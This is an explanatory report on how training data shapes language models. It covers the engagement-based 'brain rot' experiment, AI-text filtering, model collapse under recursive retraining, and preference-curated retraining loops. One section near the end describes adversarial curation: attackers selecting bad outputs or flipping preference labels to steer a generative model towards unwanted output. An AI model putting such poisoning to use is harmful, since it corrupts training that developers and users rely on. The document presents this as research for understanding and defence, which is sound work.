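*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong et al., 2025), the best-known experiment on popularity and training data, tested whether training on highly engaging social media posts makes a model less capable. The experiment drew on a million posts from Twitter, now X. One training set contained posts with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. The comparison set contained posts with more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set had about 1.22 million tokens.

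Xing and colleagues took four models already trained as assistants and trained them further on the posts. Each model went through the posts three times and then had a short round of training in following instructions. The table shows how Llama 3 8B's scores changed as the share of popular short posts rose. The reasoning test, ARC-Challenge, consists of school science questions that the model answers step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text, and one of its tasks is to pick out the most common words.

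| Share of popular short posts | Reasoning | RULER, all tasks | RULER, common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 83.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 61.8 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 62.7 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 52.3 |

In most of its wrong answers on the reasoning test, the model trained only on popular short posts had given no reasoning at all.

The widely quoted numbers come from Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four models overall. Going from 0% to 100% popular short posts lowered its reasoning score by 14.9 points and its RULER score by 18.7. Both scores also fell for the other three models. Qwen2.5 7B lost 4.5 and 4.3 points, Qwen3 4B lost 3.9 and 0.8, and the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B lost 6.7 and 20.2.

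Xing and colleagues also sorted posts by one property at a time, because brevity alone could have caused the damage. Llama trained on popular posts of any length scored 16.6 points lower on reasoning and 13.7 points lower on RULER than Llama trained on posts with no engagement. Sorting only by length gave gaps of 10.0 and 16.9 points, respectively. Popularity therefore seems to matter apart from length, especially for reasoning.

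Popularity also seems to capture something that a quality rating misses. When Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort the posts into junk and high quality instead, the gaps were smaller, at 8.9 points for reasoning and 7.6 for RULER. It is less clear why popular posts are harmful. The popular short posts were angrier and more negative than the comparison posts, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of tone.

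More training repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues increased the instruction practice from 5,000 examples to 50,000, or 4.8 times as many tokens as the posts contained. Llama's reasoning score, which had fallen 20 points, was still 17.3 points below the original model's. The RULER score recovered more, from 22.9 points below the original to 9 points below. Additional training on ordinary web text helped less than instruction practice did. The amount of repair training was small by commercial standards, so these results don't show that the damage is permanent.

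### How much of the damage came from popularity

Further training on almost any text lowered Llama's scores. Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with random posts and with C4, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages, using the same amount of text each time. The original model in the table received only the instruction training.

| Text used for further training | Reasoning | RULER, all tasks |
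|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long posts with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Popular short posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Ordinary web pages produced more than half of the 20-point fall in reasoning, so the popular posts account for less than half. On RULER, random posts produced about three quarters of the fall. Half of the posts in the collection had 30 tokens or fewer, and a model trained on such short texts may get worse at handling long ones.

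When Xing and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, so that each example changed the model less, the RULER gap between models trained on popular short posts and those trained on long unpopular ones shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. The gap on ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning barely changed, from 4.6 to 4.1. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 also declined on ARC-Challenge, from 57.8 to 52.7, but they compared it only with the original model, so some of that decline could come from further training of any kind.

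The training mixes contained a far higher share of popular short posts than a normal corpus would. Only 2.8% of the posts in the collection had more than 500 reactions. At a 20% share, popular short posts had almost no effect on Llama, although they lowered the smallest model's RULER score by about five points.

The experiment also started with a pretrained model. Llama 3 8B had already learned from about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 12 million times as many as each set of posts contained. The posts could do so much damage because they came last in training and weren't mixed with other text. The result is most relevant to companies that update an existing model with fresh social media text. If the same posts were mixed into a huge corpus, other text might offset their effect.

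Xing and colleagues estimate that social and user-generated text made up about 17% of The Pile, a public training corpus from 2020, but that category is much broader than short viral posts.

The experiment also does not test homogenization, because Xing and colleagues measured how well the models reasoned, not how varied their writing was. The popular posts used slightly more varied vocabulary than the unpopular ones and contained fewer exact duplicates, 5.1% compared with 14.1%. The posts date from 2021 to 2023, and the researchers selected them for popularity without knowing whether anyone had revised them with a tool. If a tool added a catchy opening to a careful article, the resulting text might do no such harm.

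### What other filters can remove

Deduplication removes copies, but homogenized texts are rarely similar enough to count as copies. Xing and colleagues counted posts as near-duplicates if the overlap in their character sequences was at least 0.85, or 0.90 in a stricter check. Dolezal and colleagues used a similar measure to compare style.

By the same calculation with five-word sequences, two texts can share an opening and still fall far below the 0.85 threshold. Suppose two 100-word posts start with the same 20 words and have nothing else in common. Each post contains 96 five-word sequences, and they share 16 of the 176 different ones, so the overlap is 16 / 176, or 0.09. A thousand posts could share an opening like this without any being removed. To reach 0.85, two posts would need to share about 93 consecutive words.

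An AI detector can remove more AI text, but far from all of it. Suppose 250 of 1,000 English pages are fully AI-generated, and a developer discards every page that Open Pangram flags. At the error rates Visokay and colleagues estimated for English, the developer would keep 69 AI pages and lose 34 human ones. AI text would still make up about 9% of the remaining pages.

Older detectors could be much worse. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that one flagged nearly all the text in academic papers and another flagged very little, regardless of how much of it was AI text.

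Discarding a page that mixes human and AI writing also discards the human part. *LLMTrace* (2025) provides training data for detectors that locate the AI-written passages within a text. It includes mixed examples made by removing sentences from human texts and having a model fill the gaps. Such detectors could help when someone has pasted in a paragraph from a chatbot. They are less suited to a draft in which an assistant has changed a few words in every sentence, since there is no separate AI passage to cut.

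*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores whole batches of text instead of single pages. The score combines vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. The method compares each batch with text from before chatbots became common and discards the most unusual batches. Because two of the measures concern variety, it might also flag human writing that had become very uniform, but it then risks discarding naturally repetitive text, such as legal documents.

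It's also unclear how much such filtering helps. In a small test, Myakala and colleagues found that AI text in the training data didn't make a model less accurate. They warn that discarding more text than AI wrote can do harm.

With provenance records, developers wouldn't have to guess a text's origin from its wording. The simplest record is the date of the crawl. DataComp-LM's cut-off at the end of 2022 excludes nearly all chatbot text, but also everything people have written since. For newer pages, developers usually have no record of whether a model helped write them. Even if a page were labelled as AI-edited, developers wouldn't know whether the writer was trying to raise an engagement score.

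Text that people revise by hand to raise its score would usually pass a duplicate check and an AI detector, and an accurate provenance record would list it as human-written. Whether it enters a corpus then depends mostly on the quality classifier. A classifier that selects for educational value would probably reject most ads and promotional posts, whether or not their writers used a scoring tool, but it could easily accept a clear how-to article whose author had rewritten the opening to get more clicks.

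## Retraining models on generated text

AI text that passes a developer's filters helps train the next model, whose output may later help train another. Research on model collapse tests what happens when this cycle repeats. None of the experiments described here starts with drafts that people revised to raise an engagement score.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose some feature of human writing, such as its formality, follows a bell curve. A very simple model learns the curve from 100 texts and generates 100 new values, and the next model learns from those. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the 100 values most probable. The variance of this curve is slightly too small on average, because the method measures spread around the sample's own mean, and a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. With n texts per round,

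expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance.

When n is 100, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 0.99 each round, to about 37% of the original after 100 rounds.

Most chains lose variance faster than this average suggests. The median chain keeps only about 13% of its variance, but a few keep much more by chance and pull the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the outcome of a single chain matters more than the average, because training a sequence of language models many times is too expensive. Correcting the bias in the estimate keeps the average at 100%, but the median still falls to about 36%. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that even with this correction the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1.

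Rare kinds of text disappear first. If 1% of texts are of a certain kind, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a kind that makes up 10% of texts, the chance is about 0.003%. A model that copies the frequencies in its training data can't bring back a kind of text that is missing from that data. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that when each model is trained on the previous one's output, the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus.

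Common cases eventually disappear too. If posts start with five equally common kinds of opening, the chance that two posts open the same way rises from 20% to an average of 71% after 100 rounds of retraining on 100 generated posts each.

Real corpora are so large that sampling error alone would hardly matter. With a million texts per round, the expected variance would still be 99.99% of the original after 100 rounds. A model that consistently produces common text too often is a bigger problem, because a larger sample doesn't correct that bias. If the text generated in each round had 10% less variance than the text the model learned from, only 35% of the original variance would remain after ten rounds.

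### Language models trained on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, gave it passages of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64. They then trained the next model on these continuations, and the published examples run to the ninth generation. The ninth-generation model responded to a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

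The models produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some oddities that it would never have generated. The researchers may have made this worse by generating text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, while chatbots usually choose words with some randomness.

The damage was smaller than the text about jackrabbits suggests. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text. The first model scored 34, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. As Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025), perplexity rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation, performance declined only slightly. However, they also trained these models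 for ten passes instead of five, which may explain part of the improvement.

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured variety directly in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They trained six generations of a 350-million-parameter model on each of three tasks. The table shows the share of three-word sequences that were distinct in samples of equal size.

| Task | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
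|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1% | 68.5% | 49.2% |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0% | 48.3% | 29.5% |
| Stories | 70.6% | 44.2% | 38.6% |

The first model's training examples were all human-written, so learning from AI text can't explain the drop between the first two columns. For stories, that drop accounts for more than four fifths of the total decline. Stories lost the least on this measure after the first generation, although Guo and colleagues conclude that creative tasks suffer most. Stories may have lost the least because the researchers let the model choose words much more freely for them than for news summaries.

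In stories and news summaries, variety in sentence structure roughly halved between the first and sixth models. Variety in meaning, measured by the average distance between embeddings, barely changed. If this holds for larger models, retraining would make texts more alike in wording and grammar well before it made their ideas more alike.

Guo and colleagues also replaced about a fifth of the story training data with new human-written stories in each round, which helped only a little. Discarding the least grammatical fifth of the generated text made the loss of variety worse. This is an early sign that choosing which texts to keep can matter as much as generating them.

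### Replacing old text or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of training a sequence of models. In one, they replaced the earlier training data with each model's output. In the other, they added the output to everything collected so far, which is closer to what happens on the web, where existing pages remain when a developer releases a new model. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Prediction error rose from round to round when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they added to it.

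Part of the benefit could have come from having more data, so they also tried replacing the old stories with a growing amount of generated text. Error still rose, though more slowly.

They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number from several others. If the first model's error is E, the error after n rounds is

n × E with replacement, and (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E with accumulation.

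If each round's generated data replaces the previous data, the squared error after 100 rounds is 100E, where E is the error added by the first round. If each new batch is added to the existing data, the error never exceeds π²/6 × E, or about 1.64E, because the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data and its noise adds E/i².

The bell curve behaves the same way. The table shows its expected variance after 100 rounds, as a share of the original. In the middle column, the only problem is the small sample of 100 texts per round. In the last column, the samples are huge, but generated text always has 10% less variance than the text the model learned from.

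| What each model learns from | Small samples | Model that favours common text |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest generated text | 37% | 0.003% |
| 90% latest generated text, 10% new human text | 95% | 53% |
| All text so far, with no new human text | 98% | 66% |

Keeping old text works very well against random errors, which partly cancel out. It works less well against a consistent preference, because every batch shifts the text in the same direction. The 98% will hardly fall any further, but the 66% will keep falling slowly unless new human text is added. The 53% has already settled, because human text makes up a tenth of every batch. A consistent preference may also be why fresh human stories helped so little in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

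The regression proof assumes that each round adds only random noise, so it doesn't apply to this case. It also covers only error, which can stay low while rare kinds of text disappear. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests on face images, the models trained on accumulated data lost details such as glasses, and their error rose slowly.

### Harm that more data can't remove

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite, that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They also analysed linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. The synthetic data follows a slightly wrong rule, and the rule stays equally wrong however much data there is. With a very large training set, the extra error is about

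p² × Δ,

where p is the synthetic share and Δ is the error from the wrong rule itself.

For p = 1%, the extra error is one ten-thousandth of Δ. "Strong" therefore means that more data can't remove the harm, even if the harm is small. Visokay and colleagues estimate an AI share of 24% for crawlable web pages. In a corpus with that share, the extra error would be about 6% of Δ.

The two results are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that error stays bounded, and Dohmatob and colleagues show that it doesn't fall to zero as it would with unlimited real data. Even in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof, generated text is a poor substitute for new human text. Ten rounds of accumulation leave the error at 1.55E, while the same amount of real data would have cut it to about a tenth of E.

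Δ may also shrink as models improve, which would reduce the harm. But if Δ reflects a lasting bias, such as one toward typical text, better models might not remove it.

### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Three concern error on real data: any increase, a catastrophic increase, or an increase without limit. Four others concern the loss of all variety, the loss of rare cases, the merging or loss of whole categories, and the appearance of text unlike anything in the real data. The eighth is a change in how much models improve with more data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition.

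The same result can count as collapse under one definition but not another. In one experiment with an image model, error doubled by the fifth round and then stayed level. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because error had stopped rising.

In *Position*, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions assume developers throw away all earlier data. They expect error to stay under control but rare kinds of text to disappear at an unknown rate. They also calculate that if sampling were the only source of error, people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. This calculation leaves out any consistent preference for common text, so it is little help in estimating how soon variety might fall. Schaeffer and one of the three coauthors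 also worked on the accumulation study, so *Position* isn't an independent assessment of that study.

In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that image models can lose variety much sooner than the theory of shrinking variance suggests. When each model learned only from the previous one's images, later models began to copy their training images instead of producing new ones. Larger training sets delayed this.

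In *FORTIFAI*, Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) tried to make the cycle more realistic for language models by adding new human text at every stage. The human share fell from 100% at the first stage to about a sixth at the sixth. With fewer than six stages, they couldn't reliably observe collapse. Their setup was still harsher than the web in one way, because the latest model rewrote all the earlier text at each stage, while most old web pages stay as they are.

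### Synthetic data that developers choose

Developers also train on generated text on purpose. The small model IMU-1 learned partly from synthetic textbooks, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training a language model entirely on synthetic data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the stories in TinyStories, and very small models trained on them can write coherent, simple English. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used TinyStories in their language experiments, so their "real" data was also synthetic.

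These successes are compatible with the collapse experiments because the training methods differ. A developer can have a strong model write about chosen subjects, discard bad examples and train a new model once. In the collapse experiments, small models usually train repeatedly on the unfiltered output of similar small models. The successes with synthetic data show that generated text can teach a model useful skills, but a model can gain skills while its writing becomes less varied.

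*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that keeping real data can reduce it. Other countermeasures include changes to the training method and watermarks that identify generated text. The review also recommends watching for early signs of collapse, such as fewer distinct word sequences and worse performance on rare subjects. These signs would be more useful to a developer than average error, which can hide a loss of variety.

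### Why some human text drifts more

*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the original human text affects how much later models change. The human text consisted of posts from Twitter and Reddit and paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each of the 20 generations started from a fresh base model of one to two billion parameters and learned from 4,000 texts drawn from a growing pool of human and generated text.

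On one set of tweets, hardly anything changed when a sixteenth of the new text in each round was synthetic. Quality and variety in meaning fell further as the share rose to a half, but larger shares did little extra harm. The effect also varied greatly between collections, even those from the same platform, and one Reddit collection lost much more variety and quality than another.

To find out why, they divided four of the collections into 800 groups of similar texts and ran two chains on each. Groups with more varied wording tended to lose more quality and more variety in meaning, while groups with higher-quality text tended to lose less of both. When they analysed all the groups together, those with more variety in meaning tended to lose less quality, but the link between initial and later variety in meaning was clear only within some collections. They didn't change one property while holding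 the others fixed, so these results are correlations.

The losses were also measured against the first model's output, so text that a scoring tool had already made uniform might seem stable in such a test because it had little variety left.

Changes mostly stayed within one kind of text. When Kovač and colleagues trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together, only 3 of the 21 significant links crossed between sources. Homogenized social media posts might therefore affect the posts a later model writes much more than its encyclopedia articles. But these models received separate instructions for each kind of text, which may have helped keep the styles apart.

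Generated tweets based on those of US senators also drifted towards political neutrality, as neutral tweets replaced those at both extremes.

### Why edited text fits neither category

Collapse experiments usually treat each text as either real or synthetic. Xie and Hu write the training data in round t as

(1 − λ) × human text + λ × model text,

where λ is the synthetic share. A post that someone drafted and an assistant revised doesn't belong in either term. The person may have supplied the topic, facts and argument, while the model supplied the opening and half the wording. Counting the post as human ignores what the model changed, and counting it as synthetic ignores new information that no earlier model could have provided.

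Dohmatob and colleagues call any data synthetic if it differs from the data they test the model on, so their definition can include edited text. But developers then have to decide whether the model should write as people did before ChatGPT, which makes polished posts a source of error, or match what people publish now, which makes those posts correct examples.

Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a method by Zhu and colleagues that is closer to editing, because it changes only parts of human-written text. The proof that it prevents model collapse assumes that the number of edits falls by a fixed proportion each generation. In a test with GPT-2, the number fell only slightly. Nothing suggests that people will use writing assistants less each year, so the proof gives little reason to think that text edited by these assistants won't cause collapse.

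The bell curve shows why the variety in people's own drafts matters. Suppose an assistant moves every draft a tenth of the way towards the average text. The variance falls to 0.9², or 81%, of its original value. If people keep writing drafts as varied as before, it stays at 81% however many times developers retrain the model. If people's next drafts are only as varied as the last round's published texts, each round removes another 19% of the remaining variance, and 12% of the original is left after ten rounds.

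Guo and colleagues wanted to use AI text that real users had posted, but they couldn't find a suitable dataset. Kovač and colleagues list as a limitation that no people took part in the cycle. Researchers could train three chains of models on the same set of topics, one using human drafts, one using AI revisions of those drafts, and one using texts that a model wrote from scratch. The comparison would show how much of the harm from synthetic text remains when a person wrote the first draft, but not whether people's later drafts become less varied.

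Shabgahi and colleagues' remedy could apply to edited text because it doesn't require anyone to label a document as human or synthetic. During training, it ignores any token the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. In their experiments, models could be trained this way on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance declined. With an edited post, the method might skip a stock phrase from the assistant and still learn from an unusual detail the writer added. It would also skip predictable words the writer chose, and it wouldn't restore anything the assistant deleted.

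## Retraining models on text selected by preference

People who write with AI usually keep only the version they like best, or the one a tool scores highest, so later models learn from text that has already been selected. Researchers call this selection curation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when models are repeatedly retrained on curated output. Of all the theory on retraining, this work is the closest to engagement scoring. Its main example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users choose one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures.

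### The selection rule

In each round, a model generates K candidates and a person keeps one. The chance of keeping candidate x_k is

e^(r(x_k)) / (e^(r(x₁)) + … + e^(r(x_K))),

where the reward r(x) measures how much people like text x. With two candidates, this is the formula behind AdLlama's reward model. The next model learns from many such choices. If K is very large and the new model copies the frequencies in the selected text exactly, then

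p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × e^(r(x)) / E_{p_t}[e^r].

Here p_t(x) is the probability that the model in round t writes x, and E_{p_t}[e^r] is the average of e^r over everything that model writes. Text becomes more common if its e^r is above this average and rarer if it is below.

Suppose a model uses two styles equally often, and e^r is 1.2 for the style people prefer and 1 for the other. Each round of retraining multiplies the ratio of the preferred style to the other by 1.2. The preferred style's share of the output rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 86% after ten and 97% after 20.

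The size of the shift depends on the number of candidates and how strictly people choose. If people see only two candidates, the first round raises the preferred style's share to 52% instead of 55%. But a tool that always keeps the higher-scoring of two drafts would raise it to 75%, because the other style is kept only when both drafts use it.

### What selection does in the long run

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r keeps rising towards the highest value available, e^(r*). The increase in each round is at least

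((K − 1) / K) × Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where Var(e^r) is the variance of e^r among the model's outputs. The guaranteed gain is therefore largest when people like some outputs much more than others. This variance eventually shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the reward has an upper limit and that the first model sometimes writes text at or very near it.

Texts can still differ when the variance in reward is zero. If the first model sometimes writes text with the highest reward, the final model keeps all the texts that tie for it, in their original proportions to each other. For example, if three styles start at 50%, 40% and 10%, and people like the last two equally and more than the first, those two end at 80% and 20%. Exact ties are probably rare with real scores.

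When each round selects from many candidates, t rounds of selection have the same effect as one ideal run of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 1/t, so ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1. If the penalty is weak, a single round of training like AdLlama's can therefore shift a model as far as many rounds of users' choices.

### Why the human text matters

Developers usually train on other text too. If a share α of each round's data comes from a fixed reference collection, such as human writing, the rule becomes

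p_{t+1}(x) = α × p_ref(x) + (1 − α) × (probability of x in the selected text),

where p_ref(x) is the probability of x in the reference collection. For a model that starts out matching the reference, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r stays above its level in the reference text. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the reference, but only if α is greater than (K − 1)/K. With Midjourney's four candidates, more than 75% of the data would have to come from the reference.

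Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) show in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that, under the same condition, the model settles at the same result wherever it starts. With unlimited candidates, any α above zero is enough as long as some of the reference text has the highest reward. Fewer candidates mean weaker selection, so the strict condition for small K probably reflects the method of proof rather than a real danger.

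The table continues the two-style illustration. The model always starts at 50%, and the selection weight is always 1.2.

| Training data in each round | Preferred style after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only selected text | 86% | 97% | 100% |
| Half selected text, half human text split 50/50 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Half selected text, half human text split 70/30 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
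| Half selected text, half human text that copies the latest model's mix | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| The original human text and all selected text so far, in equal batches | 59% | 62% | 100% |

Selection hardly reduces variety when the human text is varied. The preferred style settles at 54% of texts, and the chance that two texts share a style stays at about 50%. If scoring tools have already moved human writing to a 70/30 split between styles, that chance rises to 61%, mostly because the human text is itself less varied.

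Human text also no longer prevents the change if people imitate the models. In the fourth row, half the data still comes from people, but this only halves the speed of the change at first. Keeping old text, as in the last row, slows the change much more but doesn't stop it either.

### Experiments with images

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on simple two-dimensional data and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including planes. None of their experiments used text. In each round, the image model generated 50,000 pictures and the researchers kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed a plane, planes came to dominate the generated pictures within ten rounds.

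They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. The class shares became more and more unequal, even though the reward wasn't meant to favour any class, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the data were real photographs, the shares stayed roughly equal, and the reward still rose before levelling off. Similarly, an engagement score meant to reward clarity could favour whichever style is easiest for the scoring model to judge.

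This theory treats people's tastes as fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead let tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. Without real data, a class of picture that has an early advantage can keep it permanently. Planes made up more than 95% of the pictures by round 20 when users initially preferred planes, and cats came to dominate when users initially preferred cats. With 90% real data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

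The proof that enough real data leads to a single outcome doesn't cover that experiment, because at the selection strength used there, the proof applies only if selected pictures make up less than one in ten billion of the training data. The experiment suggests that far less real data is enough in practice.

Wei, Xie and colleagues also tried choosing the real data to protect four classes: frogs, horses, ships and trucks. When half the training data was real and that half was split evenly among all ten classes, these four ended at 5.9% to 7.7% each. When only a third of the data was real but almost all of that third came from the four classes, each stayed above 8%. A developer could protect rare writing styles in the same way, but would have to know which ones were at risk, and the other styles would then depend almost entirely on the model's output.

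### Groups with different tastes

Readers disagree about what they like, and this can preserve variety even without human text. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study a model whose outputs face two different rewards. The first reward decides each choice with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. They prove, for large K, that both groups' favourites survive under these conditions:

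- The two groups have separate favourites, and the first model produces some of each.
- Each group likes the other's favourites much less than its own.
- Neither group makes too small a share of the choices.
- Text that is nobody's favourite loses ground in every round.

As the tastes move further apart, the final shares approach q and 1 − q.

The two-style illustration shows how demanding this is. If one group prefers the first style by a factor of w and the other prefers the second style by the same factor, the first style settles at

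(q(w + 1) − 1) / (w − 1),

or at 0% or 100% if the formula gives a value outside that range. With a mild preference of w = 1.2, a group that makes 52% of the choices ends up with 72% of the text, and a group that makes 55% ends up with all of it. With w = 5, a group that makes 55% of the choices gets only about 58% of the text. Mild differences in taste therefore preserve both styles only if the groups are almost equal in size.

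Falahati and colleagues also found partial losses of variety in experiments with CIFAR-10. They measured variety by entropy, which can be converted into a number of equally common classes. After 25 rounds, the original ten classes had fallen to the equivalent of 3.0 with two equally frequent preferences and 5.4 with five. With two preferences split 70/30, almost every picture belonged to one class.

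They also retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds on selected samples of its own answers. In one version, a helpfulness score and a safety score each made half the choices. About 60% of the two-word sequences in the answers were then distinct, compared with 47% to 49% when one score made every choice. Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to writing tools because it measures wording after repeated selection by a score. But the scores came from other models, and neither was meant to predict engagement.

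A model's output can lose variety even when people disagree about what they like, if their disagreements average out. Zhao and colleagues represent differences between people by adding independent random variation to each candidate's reward, so nobody consistently prefers a particular style. Without reference text, the model still ends up producing only what people like most on average.

A scoring tool can turn the first kind of disagreement into the second by averaging all readers' preferences into one score. If 52% of readers prefer one style and 48% prefer the other equally strongly, the average score favours the majority's style for every draft. Separate scores for different audiences could avoid this.

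### Selection that works against readers

Some of the people choosing may want the opposite of what most users want. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform. They prove that genuine users' average reward still rises if the attackers' reward is positively correlated with genuine users' reward across the model's outputs. If the correlation is negative, the average is no longer guaranteed to rise, but it still can if the attackers are few or their preferences are weak.

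A small group with strong preferences can outweigh a large group with mild ones. If genuine users choose the first style 1.2 times as often as the second, and attackers choose the second 5 times as often as the first, attackers need to make only 12% of the choices to cancel out the genuine users' preference in the first round.

Wei and Zhang used CIFAR-10 to test an attack that reversed 20% of the preference labels used to train the selection score. When they chose the labels that would do the most damage, the model ended up producing mainly the classes users liked least. Reversing labels at random did less harm. Adding real photographs moved the class shares back towards those in the real data, but not towards what users wanted.

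The same mathematics applies to honest mistakes, as with the headline scorer in Jung and An's study that wrongly favoured questions.

### How well the theory fits published text

The theory covers only the step from selected text to the next model, and it assumes that the selected text reaches the training data. It also predicts the final result better than the speed, which depends on a selection weight that nobody has measured for real writing tools. Weights of 1.2 and 1.001 lead to the same final model, but the preferred style reaches 97% in 20 rounds with the first and takes more than 3,600 with the second. Each round is a new generation of models trained on newly published text, so the first few rounds matter most. With a weight of 1.2 and no human text, the preferred style reaches 63% after three rounds.

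The theory assumes that everyone chooses by one reward, but writers also publish text because it is accurate, because an employer approved it or because they had no time to compare drafts. Reasons unrelated to style only slow the spread of the preferred style. If people published half of a model's text without selection, that style would still reach 71% after ten rounds. Reasons that consistently favour other styles can weaken the result itself, as in Falahati and colleagues' model.

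Models from several companies also learn from the same web. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, find that models become more alike when they train on one another's output, even without selection. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) adds selection to such a system and concludes that even well-meant selection can backfire. Results for a single model retrained on its own output are therefore only a rough guide to what happens on the web.

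The result is also weaker for subject matter because people keep supplying new topics. New topics do less to protect style. Zhao and colleagues point out that their results apply separately to each prompt, so posts about a thousand different topics could still all have similar openings. The facts and wording in people's own drafts also work like reference text, as long as the tool doesn't edit them out.

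Filtering is a second round of selection, so it can speed up, slow or reverse the process. If a filter keeps text in the preferred style 10% more often than other text, the weight rises from 1.2 to 1.32. If it keeps that style 20% less often, the weight falls to 0.96 and the style slowly becomes rarer. A classifier that selects educational text could have either effect, depending on the style.

Later training on chosen examples and human ratings can correct a habit that developers have noticed, such as opening too many posts with a question. It can also strengthen the habit, since raters may share the tastes that made it popular. This training is probably least helpful for styles that have almost disappeared from the corpus, because the model has had few examples to learn from.
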